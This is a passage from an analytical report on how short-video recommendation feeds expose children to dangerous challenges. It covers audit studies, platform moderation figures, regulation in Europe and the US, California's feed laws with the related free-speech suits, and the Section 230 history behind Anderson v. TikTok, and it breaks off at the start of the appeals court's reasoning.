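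The labels are also uncertain. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026), pairs of native speakers independently judged 300 videos against TikTok's rules and disagreed about whether a video was harmful in about one case in five.

An audit can show which videos a feed offered to an account with a given stated age and history, and whether the feed changed when the account behaved differently. It can't show how many children saw or copied those videos, and without a comparison feed, it can't show that the recommender system amplified them.

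### How much of the feed is dangerous challenges?

The clearest figure comes from China, where *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated teenagers on two short-video apps, Kwai and Douyin (TikTok's Chinese sister app). The researchers set up 12 accounts with ages from 13 to 17. Three started with no activity, while the other nine first liked 10 to 20 ordinary videos and followed 30 to 50 typical creators. The accounts collected 168,165 recommended videos in July, October and December 2025, and the researchers classified them with an AI model they had trained on 3,510 hand-labelled examples.

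| Category | Videos flagged | Share of all videos |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised videos of minors | 5,468 | 3.25% |
| Life-threatening risk-taking | 1,724 | 1.03% |
| Unhealthy lifestyles, such as smoking | 1,073 | 0.64% |
| Youth violence | 799 | 0.48% |
| Self-injury and extreme body modification | 386 | 0.23% |
| Bizarre but physically safe challenges | 254 | 0.15% |
| Two other categories | 564 | 0.34% |
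| All harmful videos | 10,268 | 6.11% |

Sexual content accounts for more than half of the headline figure of 6.11%. Dangerous challenges fall under life-threatening risk-taking, which made up about 1% of the feed, but that category also includes motorcycle stunts and homemade explosives that nobody presented as a dare. The only category with "challenges" in its name covers odd but safe acts, such as eating off the floor like an animal. Dangerous challenges therefore probably made up less than 1% of these feeds.

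Dangerous videos can matter even if they make up less than 1% of a feed. Xue and colleagues cite research finding that the median TikTok user watches about 90 videos a day. At that pace, a teenager whose feed was 1% life-threatening stunts would see roughly one a day.

The model's errors make the 1% figure less certain. In testing, it wrongly flagged 3.4% of harmless videos. If it did the same in ordinary feeds, more than half of the 10,268 flagged videos would be harmless. The real error rate must have been lower, because the model flagged only 2.9% of one account's feed in October and none of the 8,551 videos collected in the apps' restricted youth modes, but it is unclear how much lower. On the other hand, the study counted only videos that feature or target adolescents, so it may have left out stunts by adults that a teenager could copy. Some uploaders also disguise what their videos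 show, which can cause both researchers' and platforms' models to miss them.

Saffari and Pierri give the only other separate count of dangerous activities and challenges. They ran 36 TikTok accounts in France, Italy and Sweden, with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40, and collected 36,971 videos from feeds and searches. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled a sample of them, once from the whole clip and once from eight still frames plus the text and speech. Of the 3,417 videos labelled both ways, at least one method flagged 95 (2.8%) as dangerous activities or challenges, but both flagged only 40. The sample mixed feed and search results, and some of the searches were for dangerous challenges, so the share in feeds alone is unknown.

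Judging by the human labels, this count could be too low. People labelled 100 videos from the French accounts and found about 20 harmful, with dangerous activities and challenges the largest category. Across all three countries, the model with still frames found only 52% of the videos that people had labelled harmful. For videos that both people and the model marked as harmful, the main category matched only 29% of the time, and the mismatched categories included dangerous challenges and shocking content.

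Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, had people label 3,000 videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Their "Mental and Behavioural Health" category included dangerous challenges, self-harm and eating disorders. For accounts set up as 13-year-olds that only scrolled, this category made up 5.5% of the videos on YouTube, 2.7% on Instagram and 1.7% on TikTok. If the labellers followed the scheme, the shares for dangerous challenges alone were no higher than these figures and could be much lower. The labellers rated nearly all the videos in the category as low in severity. One example was a comic skit about a viral trend of breaking into a dormitory.

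The remaining audits give no figure for dangerous challenges. Xue and colleagues list them among their 13 categories but publish only totals for all harmful content. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (Xue, Nishimine and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team, analyses 4,492 short videos from an audit with 396 profiles, some registered as eight-year-olds. Its human coders marked videos as "problematic" or "mentally distressing" and had no category for challenges.

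AutoLike, the software that Le and colleagues built to steer a TikTok account, includes dangerous challenges in its list of possible topics, but none of its eight experiments tested that topic. Its example hashtag for the topic refers to a dare about waist size, which is more related to eating disorders than to the stunts that have killed children.

| Audit | Platforms | Accounts | Videos | Labelling | Figure for dangerous challenges |
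|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Douyin, Kwai | 12 | 168,165 | Specially trained model | About 1% of the feed, including other stunts |
| Saffari and Pierri | TikTok | 36 | 36,971, of which the model labelled about 5,200 | General model, checked against people | 2.8% of a sample, feed and search combined |
| Eltaher and colleagues | TikTok, YouTube, Instagram | 10 | 3,000 | People | None |
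| Xue and colleagues | TikTok | 20 | Over 7,000 | General model, from captions | None |
| Le and colleagues | TikTok | 8 | About 1,200 | General model, from captions and speech | None |

### Do younger accounts see more harmful videos?

Eltaher and colleagues report that feeds usually do push dangerous content to minors. On YouTube, 15% of the videos in the 13-year-old account's feed were harmful, compared with 8.2% for the 18-year-old account. On TikTok, the figures were 7.8% and 5.7%. The first harmful video appeared in the younger accounts' feeds after about three minutes on YouTube and four on TikTok.

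But the study had only one account for each combination of platform, age and behaviour. The TikTok gap is small enough to be chance, and even the larger YouTube gap could be due to one unusual account. A second person reviewed only the videos that the first had called harmful, so the review could correct false alarms but not find harmful videos that the first person had missed.

Xue and colleagues used more accounts and found little difference between minors and adults. In Italy, they ran ten TikTok accounts as 13-year-olds and ten as users just over 18. Each account scrolled through 88 videos a day for four days. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified the videos by their captions and flagged a median of 2.3% for the younger accounts and 3.4% for the adult accounts. Two of the younger accounts were far above the rest, at about 14% and 25%.

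One TikTok audit used GPT-4o to flag harmful videos, found similar results for younger and adult users, and concluded that the platform may not meaningfully protect younger users. But when three Italian speakers watched 50 videos from each age group, half of them from searches, they judged 15 of the younger group's videos harmful and 26 of the adults'. Only 59% of the videos that GPT-4o flagged were harmful according to these human labels, so the age groups may look similar partly because GPT-4o can't tell harmful videos from harmless ones by their captions.

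Saffari and Pierri separate videos that TikTok restricts to adults from videos it bans for everyone. In Italy and Sweden, accounts registered as 13-year-olds got less of the adult material, such as sexually suggestive clips, than those registered as 40-year-olds, but no less of the banned material, which includes dangerous challenges. In Sweden, banned material made up 15.1% of the 13-year-olds' feeds and 5.5% of the 40-year-olds'. The gap was smaller in France and Italy. This fits a system that filters adult content by age and relies on moderation to catch banned videos. However, the banned category also includes hate speech, harassment and misinformation, so these figures don't show that younger accounts saw more dangerous challenges.

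### What happens when an account shows interest?

AutoLike is useful evidence, although it didn't test challenges. Le and colleagues designed it to learn by trial and error which actions push a feed towards a topic. Full training would have taken thousands of videos per topic, so they tested a simpler version that liked a video if a classifier judged it relevant and skipped it otherwise. Once the account had liked at least four of the last ten videos, it scrolled on without liking anything, to see whether the feed kept showing the topic. A control account only scrolled.

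The account that liked pet videos got about three times as many of them as the control, and the one that liked sports videos got about twice as many. Both rates stayed roughly the same after the accounts stopped liking videos. An account that liked sad videos of any kind got no more of them than the control. The feed seems to respond to topics rather than moods, so it would presumably also respond to an interest in stunts. Each topic had only one run, so the exact multiples aren't reliable.

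On the Chinese apps, a feed could become more harmful even when the account didn't press like. Zhou and colleagues had one account open the comments on more than 50 harmful videos. In October, 4% of its feed was harmful. On the day it opened the comments in December, the share was 32%. It rose to 51% the next day and fell to about 12% within a week. The change is large, but it comes from a single account, with no matched account that didn't open the comments. The figures also cover every kind of harm, so we don't know whether the account received more dangerous dares.

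Searching had much less effect on the feed. Saffari and Pierri's accounts scrolled, searched for 21 terms linked to harmful content and then scrolled again. The harmful share of their feeds changed by only a few percentage points. Eltaher and colleagues included the word "challenge" in a set of mildly risky searches. Over three rounds of scrolling, the harmful share of the younger account's feed fell on TikTok and rose from 7% to 10.5% on YouTube. The accounts in both studies barely watched the videos they found, so a child who searches for a dare and then watches ten videos of it might see a larger change.

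### Why the findings are hard to repeat

Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat two TikTok audits that other researchers published in 2022 and 2024. These audits measured how strongly a user's actions shape the feed and didn't cover harmful content. The work took about nine person-months. The code for one audit was incomplete and the code for the other was unavailable, so the team had to reconstruct details such as how long the accounts should watch each video. In some cases the published description didn't match the code.

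TikTok had also changed. About one item in four was now an advertisement, and the structure of the site's pages changed several times during the project, so the team had to rewrite its scripts. One of the original audits had relied on interest in a sports event that was long over. TikTok banned five of the team's accounts during the tests and 15 more afterwards. It banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the team had to give up there. The cause may have been that some proxy servers, which make an account appear to be in a chosen country, were not where the provider said they were.

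The original audits had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, while Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos did. But when they requested their accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing, although the viewing history was almost complete. The same happened to ordinary accounts that used only the website. An audit that likes videos on TikTok's website may therefore be testing an action that the recommender system never receives. AutoLike avoided this problem by using the app on a real phone.

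Even the choice of measure could change the conclusion. On a strict measure of shared hashtags, accounts in different countries had far less in common than accounts in the same country. On a looser measure, similarity was still about 65% between countries, compared with 80–90% within the same country.

This limits how long the audits' figures on harmful content stay useful, though it doesn't mean the audits are wrong. In the Chinese study, the harmful share of one account's feed fell from 14.6% in July 2025 to 2.9% in October, after a government crackdown in September.

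### Are scripted accounts anything like children?

A real 13-year-old has friends, several apps and years of viewing history, and lingers on some videos while skipping others. Scripted accounts reproduce almost none of this. Saffari and Pierri's accounts waited only half a second to a second between scrolls. Eltaher and colleagues' accounts spent about 20 seconds on every English-language video, regardless of its content.

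The researchers accept the objection. Eltaher and colleagues say they deliberately kept their accounts' behaviour to a minimum to isolate the effect of stated age. Zhou and colleagues based their accounts' behaviour on a survey of 683 Chinese pupils, but acknowledge that the accounts lacked real friendships and long histories, and that the apps may have treated them as bots. Saffari and Pierri say their results are an upper bound on what the feed can serve under simple rules of behaviour, not an estimate of what real users see.

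The result is probably not an upper bound for every child. Exposure could range from almost no dares for a child who watches only dance videos to far more than any of these accounts were shown for a child who keeps replaying stunts.

Many children also give a false age, so an account registered as a 13-year-old's may show little of what a ten-year-old sees on an adult's account. Eltaher and colleagues chose YouTube's least restrictive parental settings to represent a child with little parental supervision. This is realistic, but the 15% they found shouldn't be applied to children whose parents use stricter settings.

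Critics also object that many audits have no baseline feed. Most do include a comparison, such as adult accounts, the same account before a search, or AutoLike's control. These comparisons show whether age or behaviour changes what the recommender system selects, but not how much the system adds compared with having no recommendations, because every feed in them comes from the same system. A chronological feed would be the obvious baseline, but it would be empty for a new account that follows nobody. A fair comparison would need accounts with realistic friends and followed creators, or data from real users.

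### Recommendation, search or friends?

There is good evidence that feeds show dangerous stunts to young accounts that never searched for them, and fairly good evidence that feeds show an account more of whatever topic it responds to. There is only weak evidence that recommendation exposes minors to dangerous challenges more than search or friends do, because no audit compares all three routes and none measures how often friends pass dares to one another.

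Saffari and Pierri compare feeds with search and conclude that search is the main route to harmful content. Between 35% and 56% of the videos their searches returned were harmful, compared with 7% to 44% of the videos in the feeds beforehand. But they chose the search terms to find harmful material, and they acknowledge that a higher rate was to be expected. The figures also combine all categories of harm.

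Their conclusion also depends on comparing the share of harmful videos in feeds and in search results, but a child's exposure depends on how much they use each one. For French accounts aged 13, about 9.5% of feed videos and 41.5% of search results were harmful. At those rates, a child who watched 90 feed videos a day would see eight or nine harmful ones, and would have to watch about 21 results from searches like these to see as many. Presumably few children do that every day. Consistent with this, Ofcom found that far more children report encountering harmful content by scrolling than by searching.

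The best hint that friends spread harmful videos comes from comments on the Chinese apps. Zhou and colleagues analysed 51,287 comments on harmful videos and found that a third mainly tagged another user. Many of these were probably invitations to watch. The researchers didn't report how often people tag friends under harmless videos, or whether the tagged friends watched. In their survey, 46% to 66% of pupils, depending on age group, said they shared videos with peers, so friends could plausibly account for much of the exposure.

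Platforms could answer much of this from their own records. For every dangerous challenge they have identified, including those they later removed, they could count how many minors watched it and whether each view came from the feed, a search, a creator's profile or a shared link. For shared links, they could also check how the sender found the video. To identify minors, they could use their own estimates of users' ages, which may be more accurate than the ages users state. These records would show how minors reached the videos, but only experiments on the ranking itself could show what they would have seen without recommendations.

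## What have platforms and regulators done, and has it worked?

Platforms have banned dangerous challenges for years and remove many videos, but they publish very little that would show how many dares they miss. Regulators at first reacted to particular trends and deaths. They now increasingly target the design of the feed, and the companies are challenging this in court.

### Where each measure acts

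YouTube clarified its rules on challenges and pranks in January 2019, when people were imitating the film *Bird Box* by filming themselves doing everyday things blindfolded. It said its existing ban on videos that encouraged dangerous acts covered challenges with an inherent risk of severe physical harm, and named the Tide Pod challenge, which had peaked a year earlier. It also banned pranks that make people believe they are in serious danger or cause children severe emotional distress. For the first two months, YouTube removed offending videos without giving uploaders a strike, a penalty that can eventually lead to a channel being closed.

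TikTok announced its main changes in November 2021, together with the survey it had commissioned from Praesidio. It rewrote the warning that appears when someone searches for a harmful challenge or hoax. It also extended a system that alerts staff to sudden increases in rule-breaking videos under a hashtag, so that it would detect dangerous behaviour too. TikTok said it would remove alarmist warnings about self-harm hoaxes but leave up posts that corrected them, which makes sense because warnings spread Blue Whale and Momo.

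Both services still ban dangerous challenges, with exceptions for material such as news and education. The ban is one of several measures, each of which acts at a different point between upload and viewing.

| Measure | When it acts | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Content rule | Before the upload | People who don't know the rule or ignore it |
| Removal | At upload, or later after a report | Dares that software and moderators don't recognise |
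| Exclusion from recommendations | When the system picks videos for a feed | Views through search, profiles and shared links |
| Blocked search or hashtag, or a warning page | When someone types a known name | New names and altered spellings |
| Age check | When someone opens an account | A false date of birth |
| Teen settings | While a young person uses the account | Wrongly classified videos, or a second account |

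Blocking searches is probably the weakest of these measures, because it relies on a challenge's name and a dare can spread without one. In 2026, The Epoch Times found choking-game videos by slightly altering the names of known challenges. Blocking a search also doesn't stop a clip from appearing in a feed.

Exclusion from recommendations could do much more, because a modest cut in views can be enough to make a dare die out. Platforms can also use it when they aren't sure a video breaks the rules, since the video stays online and just isn't offered to strangers. But like removal, it works only if the platform recognises the video as a dare.

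### Why a 99% removal rate doesn't show what was missed

TikTok publishes quarterly figures on enforcement. It said it removed about 189 million videos in the second quarter of 2025, 99.1% of them before anyone reported them. Those figures cover violations of all its rules, and most of the videos had nothing to do with challenges.

The percentage describes only the videos that TikTok removed, so a high figure is not necessarily reassuring. Suppose people upload 1,000 dangerous dares to each of two hypothetical services.

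| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Dares uploaded | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Removed before any report | 891 | 99 |
| Removed after a report | 9 | 1 |
| Never removed | 100 | 900 |
| Share of removals made before a report | 99% | 99% |

Service B can advertise the same 99% of removals made before any report, even though it misses nine in ten dares. The figure may be especially misleading for dares, because viewers often enjoy them and have no reason to report them. If nobody reports the dares that the software misses, the figure rises to 100%.

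The number of removals isn't much help either. It can rise because moderation improved or because more people posted dares.

A better measure would be the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos, estimated by having people check a random sample of views. YouTube has published such an estimate since 2021, and for late 2020 it was 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views. This includes videos that moderation missed, but YouTube's own reviewers judge the sample, and the figure covers all rules and all ages. It also depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Eltaher and colleagues classed 15% of the videos shown to their YouTube account for a 13-year-old as harmful, a share nearly a hundred times as high, presumably in large part because they counted many videos that YouTube allows.

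Some internal TikTok estimates of what its moderation missed became public in 2024, when Kentucky Public Radio found that it could read blacked-out passages in the state's lawsuit against the company. TikTok called the missed content "leakage". For six kinds of content that abused or sexualised minors, the leakage rates ranged from about 30% to 100%. Several of the percentages are simple fractions, such as a third and a half, which suggests small samples. The categories don't include dares, so we can't apply these rates to dares. But they show that a company can miss a large share of the content it is looking for, even if it removes nearly all of what it catches before anyone reports it.

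According to the same documents, TikTok found that a prompt shown to teenagers after 60 minutes of use cut their average time on the app from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A drop that small would hardly change how many dares a teenager sees.

### TikTok's under-13 mode

In the United States, TikTok sends anyone who enters a birth date that makes them younger than 13 to a separate, much more limited version of the app. Children there can watch, like and report videos, but they can't search, comment, send messages or post publicly. This setting should be more likely than any other to keep dares away from young children.

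*When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 19 accounts set up as children aged three, seven or eleven. A program scrolled through the feed and took screenshots, and two researchers labelled every video by hand. They recorded 485 different videos, shown 1,471 times in total.

Nine of the 485 videos (about 2%) were inappropriate for children, nearly always because of sexual or profane song lyrics. The researchers had no separate label for challenges, but they did look for violent, scary or mature content, and they didn't cite a stunt as a reason for flagging any of the nine. Most of the feed was harmless scenery, animals and sport. This is fairly good evidence that choosing videos in advance, as TikTok says it does with an outside company, keeps most dangerous material out. The restricted youth modes of the Chinese apps had similar results.

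Children may not want to stay in the children's mode. The researchers classified 83% of the videos as not directed at children, using the definition in the US children's privacy law. The feed was also repetitive. In the longest run, 24% of the videos came up more than once, usually two or three hours of viewing apart. The content didn't differ detectably between a three-year-old's account and an eleven-year-old's. Children who lie about their age to get into the regular app lose every protection the mode offers. Figueira and colleagues argue that bored children will do this. They didn't interview or observe any children, so this is a guess, but a very plausible one.

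Parents have little control over the choice. A child can open an account without a parent's consent, and the app prompts for a parent only after an hour of viewing. It then checks that an adult is present with a single-digit multiplication problem, which many of the children could solve.

The researchers also found videos in the children's feed that no longer existed on the regular app. They don't know why the originals were gone, and the uploaders may have deleted them. But if TikTok's removals take time to reach the children's version, a dare that got in by mistake could stay there after the company had removed it from the regular app.

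### Italy's orders and Venezuela's fine

Italy acted first, after the ten-year-old girl's death in Palermo in January 2021. Its data protection authority could rule on whether TikTok was allowed to use her data, though not on what she had watched. On 22 January it ordered TikTok to stop processing the data of Italian users whose age the company hadn't established. From 9 February, TikTok made all users in Italy re-enter their date of birth to keep using the app.

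By late April TikTok had asked more than 12.5 million people their age and removed more than 500,000 accounts, making this one of the few interventions with a measurable result. About 400,000 of those accounts belonged to people who gave an age under 13, so the check mostly caught children who answered honestly. Any child who typed an earlier year of birth could keep using the app. Nobody measured whether fewer children saw or copied dares afterwards.

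In March 2024 Italy's competition authority fined three TikTok companies €10 million over the "French scar", a trend in which young people bruised their own cheeks to imitate a scar. The authority found that TikTok had not monitored such content adequately and had applied its guidelines without enough regard for how vulnerable adolescents are. It also punished TikTok for repeatedly recommending the content to users based on their profiles, although the injury was much milder than those in the blackout cases.

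TikTok disagreed with the decision, saying that searches for the trend in Italy had averaged only about 100 a day before the authority announced its investigation, and that it had long since hidden the videos from under-18s and kept them out of the For You feed. If so, TikTok used the right measures, and the dispute is about whether it used them soon enough. The number of searches doesn't show that, because people can see a video in their feed without searching for it.

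On 30 December 2024, Venezuela's Supreme Court fined TikTok US$10 million for negligence and ordered it to open an office in the country. Officials had linked the deaths of three teenagers to challenges involving chemical substances. The government had been in open conflict with several social networks since the disputed presidential election that July, so the ruling is weak evidence about what TikTok's feed had done.

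### British and European rules for feeds

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, content that encourages highly dangerous challenges is "priority content", the second of the Act's tiers. Services must prevent children of any age from encountering material in the top tier, such as pornography and encouragement of suicide. For challenges, they must protect the age groups they judge to be at risk.

Ofcom's children's code, in force since July 2025, turns this duty into specific measures. Under the one most relevant to dares, services whose recommender systems pose a medium or high risk of showing children harmful content should filter it out of children's feeds or make it less prominent. This depends on the service knowing which users are children and which videos are dares, and the audits give reason to doubt both. A service that breaks its duties can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide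 revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's first fines under the Act, in 2025, went to a message board and to companies behind pornography and "nudify" sites. None went to a large video app for recommending stunts.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, though it doesn't list dangerous challenges specifically. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to meet this requirement. They recommend turning off autoplay for minors by default and basing feeds more on what young people say they want than on what they spend time watching. The second recommendation is especially sensible for dares, because a feed would be less likely to show a girl more stunts just because she watched one twice in horror.

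The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply. It opened a case against TikTok in February 2024. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that the app's addictive design broke the law, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. TikTok can respond before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

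### The Florida and Pennsylvania lawsuits

In the United States, states have mostly pursued TikTok over what it tells parents. Florida sued the company in June 2026 under its consumer protection law and HB 3, a state law that bars children under 14 from having social media accounts. The state alleges that TikTok illegally let minors onto the platform, misrepresented the content they would find, and built features to keep them scrolling (Stanciuc, 2026, *Florida sues TikTok over its child social-media law*). The lawsuit is the first major case under HB 3, so it will also test the law.

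The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General filed its suit on 11 August 2026. It alleges that TikTok gets its "13+" rating in Apple's app store by describing sexual content, drug references and profanity as infrequent. The state argues that an honest rating would be at least 16+, and that parental controls on many phones would then stop younger children from downloading the app.

In its complaint, the state also criticizes two of TikTok's safety tools. Restricted Mode is a filter for mature content. The state alleges that accounts registered as 13-year-olds still get such content with the filter on, including in the For You feed. Family Pairing links a parent's account to a teenager's so the parent can limit screen time and turn on Restricted Mode. The state alleges that few families use it and that a teenager can get around it by logging out or switching accounts.

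These are allegations, and they are hard to judge from the public text. The state's investigators describe sexual and drug-related videos they found with a test account, but they don't say how many videos they watched in total, so we can't tell whether such videos made up 1% of the feed or 30%. Much of the rest of the text is blacked out, including most of what TikTok's staff said about Restricted Mode.

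The readable part of the complaint doesn't discuss online challenges, so even if Pennsylvania wins, the court may never decide how well TikTok handles them. A higher age rating could still keep some younger children away from the app and its challenges, but only if their parents have turned on the phone's controls.

### California's limits on personalised feeds

California has gone furthest in regulating how feeds choose videos, passing two laws that apply regardless of what the videos show.

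| | SB 976 (2024) | AB 1709 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Minors | Under-16s |
| Personalised feeds | Only with a parent's consent | Banned |
| Autoplay | Not banned in general | Banned |
| Age checks | Required from 2027 | Required before a platform offers a banned feature |

Under both laws, a feed counts as "addictive" if it selects or ranks users' posts using information about the viewer. A platform couldn't choose a 14-year-old's next video based on whether she had watched a stunt to the end. Under the newer law, reprinted in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026), under-16s could still search, follow particular creators and get videos from friends in private messages. Platforms that remove the banned features may also let them keep their accounts. The penalty is up to $50,000 per affected child for a knowing violation and up to $25,000 for a negligent one.

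The law would therefore block one of the ways dares reach children but leave several others. It also seems to allow a feed that shows everyone the same popular videos, since that uses no information about the viewer. If a dare were the most popular video of the week, a child could still be shown it without asking. But platforms could no longer target dares at children who like stunts, who are probably the most likely to copy them.

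### The free-speech dispute

The companies mainly object that choosing what to show people is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In its November 2025 suit against SB 976, TikTok compared itself to a newspaper editor and argued that the state has no more right to control what a platform shows than what a newspaper prints, Courthouse News reported. Meta compared its feeds to pamphleteers and to websites that tailor stories to their readers.

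An industry group, NetChoice, had already lost a broader challenge. EPIC, a privacy group that filed briefs supporting the law, describes the appeal court's reasoning in *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025). The Supreme Court had left open which algorithmic feeds count as expression, so NetChoice needed to show how each company's feed worked, and it hadn't. But the appeal court blocked a provision that let parents hide the number of likes in their children's feeds, because that provision regulated content.

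Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately and described their feeds in detail. In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also refused their requests to suspend the feed limits while the cases continue (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

The companies said that their feeds carry a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila answered that the software predicts what will interest each user from their past behaviour, without the companies deciding what is interesting. The result is "merely a mirror" of what the user already seems to like, so a company that shows someone a run of cat videos isn't expressing a view about cats.

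The companies also argued that personalising a feed can't be separated from moderating it, and courts do treat moderation as expression. Davila thought the two could be separated, because a company removes or demotes videos under rules its staff write, regardless of who is watching, and the ranking then uses data about the viewer. He pointed out that the two can conflict, since a company may judge content encouraging self-harm to be bad while its recommender system promotes it. The same is true of dares, which TikTok bans but its ranking can promote.

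The distinction is less clear in practice because platforms also build safety into the ranking itself, for example by subtracting points from a video that is likely to break the rules. This doesn't seem to be a serious problem for the law, since a penalty for danger depends on the video rather than the viewer, and a platform could therefore keep it. Both laws also let platforms use a signal that the user is a minor, which addresses Google's worry that it would be unable to choose suitable videos for young people.

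A better argument for the companies is that a human editor who learns what readers like and prints more of it is still speaking, and it isn't obvious why this should change when software does the learning. Davila replied that tailoring a message to an audience is protected only if there is a message to begin with. Another court could disagree, and his order is only a prediction that the companies are unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

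### The challenge to the under-16 law

On 4 November 2026, Meta, Google and TikTok filed new suits, this time against AB 1709. Meta argues that the law would make California "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech" (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). Google stresses parents' right to choose, and TikTok argues that it would have to redesign its service for younger users (The Dispute Index, 2026, *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits*).

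Google has a stronger case on parental choice than it had against SB 976, because that law lets a parent agree to a personalised feed and the newer one doesn't. But Meta may find it hard to argue that the changes are unworkable. A week before the legislature passed the bill, the company agreed to pay US states $18 billion and make similar design changes, according to KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026).

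The companies also rely on Section 230, which covers only information that others provide. This defense is hard to reconcile with their free-speech claim, which treats the feed as the company's own expression.

EFF, a digital-rights group with no stake in the companies' profits, argues that the law is effectively a ban on social media for under-16s and threatens everyone's privacy. The privacy concern is serious because, to keep a feature from 15-year-olds, a platform has to check the age of every user who wants it, including adults. The law tries to reduce the risk by having apps get an age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store, so that each app doesn't need to collect identity documents. How private and accurate this is will depend on how the operating systems and stores establish age. If they mostly accept whatever birth date a child types in, California will have the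 same problem Italy had.

EPIC replies that the law regulates manipulative design and leaves children free to use online services. EPIC is right about the text, because a platform may keep its under-16 accounts if it offers them a version without the banned features. If it isn't willing to do that, it must delete the accounts, so companies partly decide whether the law works as a design rule or as a ban.

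AB 1709 takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it. Researchers could then compare the dares that Californians see just before and just after they turn 16. The comparison would be imperfect because 16- and 17-year-olds would still need a parent's consent for a personalised feed, and some younger children will lie about their age. Even so, it would come closer to testing how personalised feeds affect exposure to dares than anything the platforms have published.

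## What did the court decide in Anderson v. TikTok?

In August 2024 a US federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from a lawsuit over the death of Nylah Anderson, the ten-year-old from Pennsylvania. The ruling revived a case that a lower court had dismissed. The appeals court did not find TikTok liable or weigh any evidence, because at that stage a court takes the facts in the complaint as true and decides only whether the law allows the claim.

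In earlier cases, appeals courts had treated recommending a user's post as part of publishing it, which Section 230 protects. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, was right to depart from those rulings, and some who like the result think the court's reasoning is weak.

### The mother's complaint

Nylah attempted the blackout challenge on 7 December 2021 and died in hospital five days later. Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, sued TikTok and its affiliate ByteDance in May 2022. In her *Complaint* (2022), she alleges that Nylah's For You page showed her a similar choking dare a few days before the attempt, and a blackout challenge video the day after the dare.

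She also alleges that TikTok knew its feed was showing the challenge to children and that some had died. She lists four children who died earlier in 2021, including the girl in Palermo and a 12-year-old boy in Oklahoma, and states that TikTok's feed had recommended the dare to each of them. The public accounts of the Palermo and Oklahoma deaths don't establish this, but the judges had to assume it was true.

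Anderson's main claims were strict product liability and negligence. Under strict liability, a company can be liable for harm caused by a defective product it sells, even if it was careful. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Anderson argued that the app and its algorithm were a defective product and that TikTok had failed to warn users about the danger. She twice stated that she was not suing TikTok as the publisher or speaker of other people's videos, since Section 230 blocks such claims.

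### The text and history of Section 230

The central sentence of Section 230, in the official text on govinfo, forbids treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A platform that helps create a post can therefore lose its protection for that post.

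Congress passed the law in 1996, after two courts had ruled on online services' liability for defamatory messages. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a judge compared CompuServe, which didn't review what its subscribers posted, to a library or bookshop, which is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that what it distributes is defamatory. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), the service screened messages to keep its boards suitable for families, so a New York judge treated it more like a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints even if it didn't know of the problem. Congress wanted to stop services from being worse off for trying to keep offensive material out.

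Courts soon read the law more broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an appeals court held that the law protects a publisher's traditional editorial functions, such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter something. It also held that the law protects distributors, even if they know about the harmful material. Most other courts followed *Zeran*, including the Third Circuit itself in *Green v. America Online* (2003).

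Two appeals courts extended this approach to recommendations in 2019. In *Force v. Facebook*, the Second Circuit held that a platform is still acting as a publisher when it uses algorithms to match posts with people's interests. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, the Ninth Circuit described recommendations and notifications as tools for passing on users' content, not as content in themselves.

### Why the trial judge dismissed the case

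The trial judge, Paul Diamond, relied on *Green*, *Force* and *Dyroff* when he dismissed the case on 25 October 2022. He explained in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (Diamond, 2022) that Section 230 applies if the defendant provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information comes from someone else. Both sides agreed that TikTok was such a service and that its users had made the videos. They disagreed only about whether Anderson's claim treated TikTok as a publisher.

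Anderson pointed to two Ninth Circuit cases that had survived a Section 230 defence. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, the parents of two boys killed in a high-speed crash blamed a Snapchat filter that recorded users' speed. In *Doe v. Internet Brands*, a woman sued a networking site for models because it hadn't warned her about two men who used the site to find victims. Diamond thought neither case helped Anderson, because her claims depended on the content of the videos, while neither of those cases depended on anything dangerous that a user had posted. He held that arranging, promoting and distributing other people's work is part of publishing it, and that it is up to Congress to decide whether the immunity is wise.

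On appeal, her lawyers argued in Saltz Mongeluzzi & Bendesky's *Appellant’s Brief and Appendix* (2023) that a recommendation carries a message of its own, roughly "This is cool. Try this." They accepted that Section 230 might well protect TikTok for hosting the videos. But they argued that TikTok could have met its duty to Nylah without deleting or changing any videos, by not sending this one to a ten-year-old.

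### The appeals court's argument

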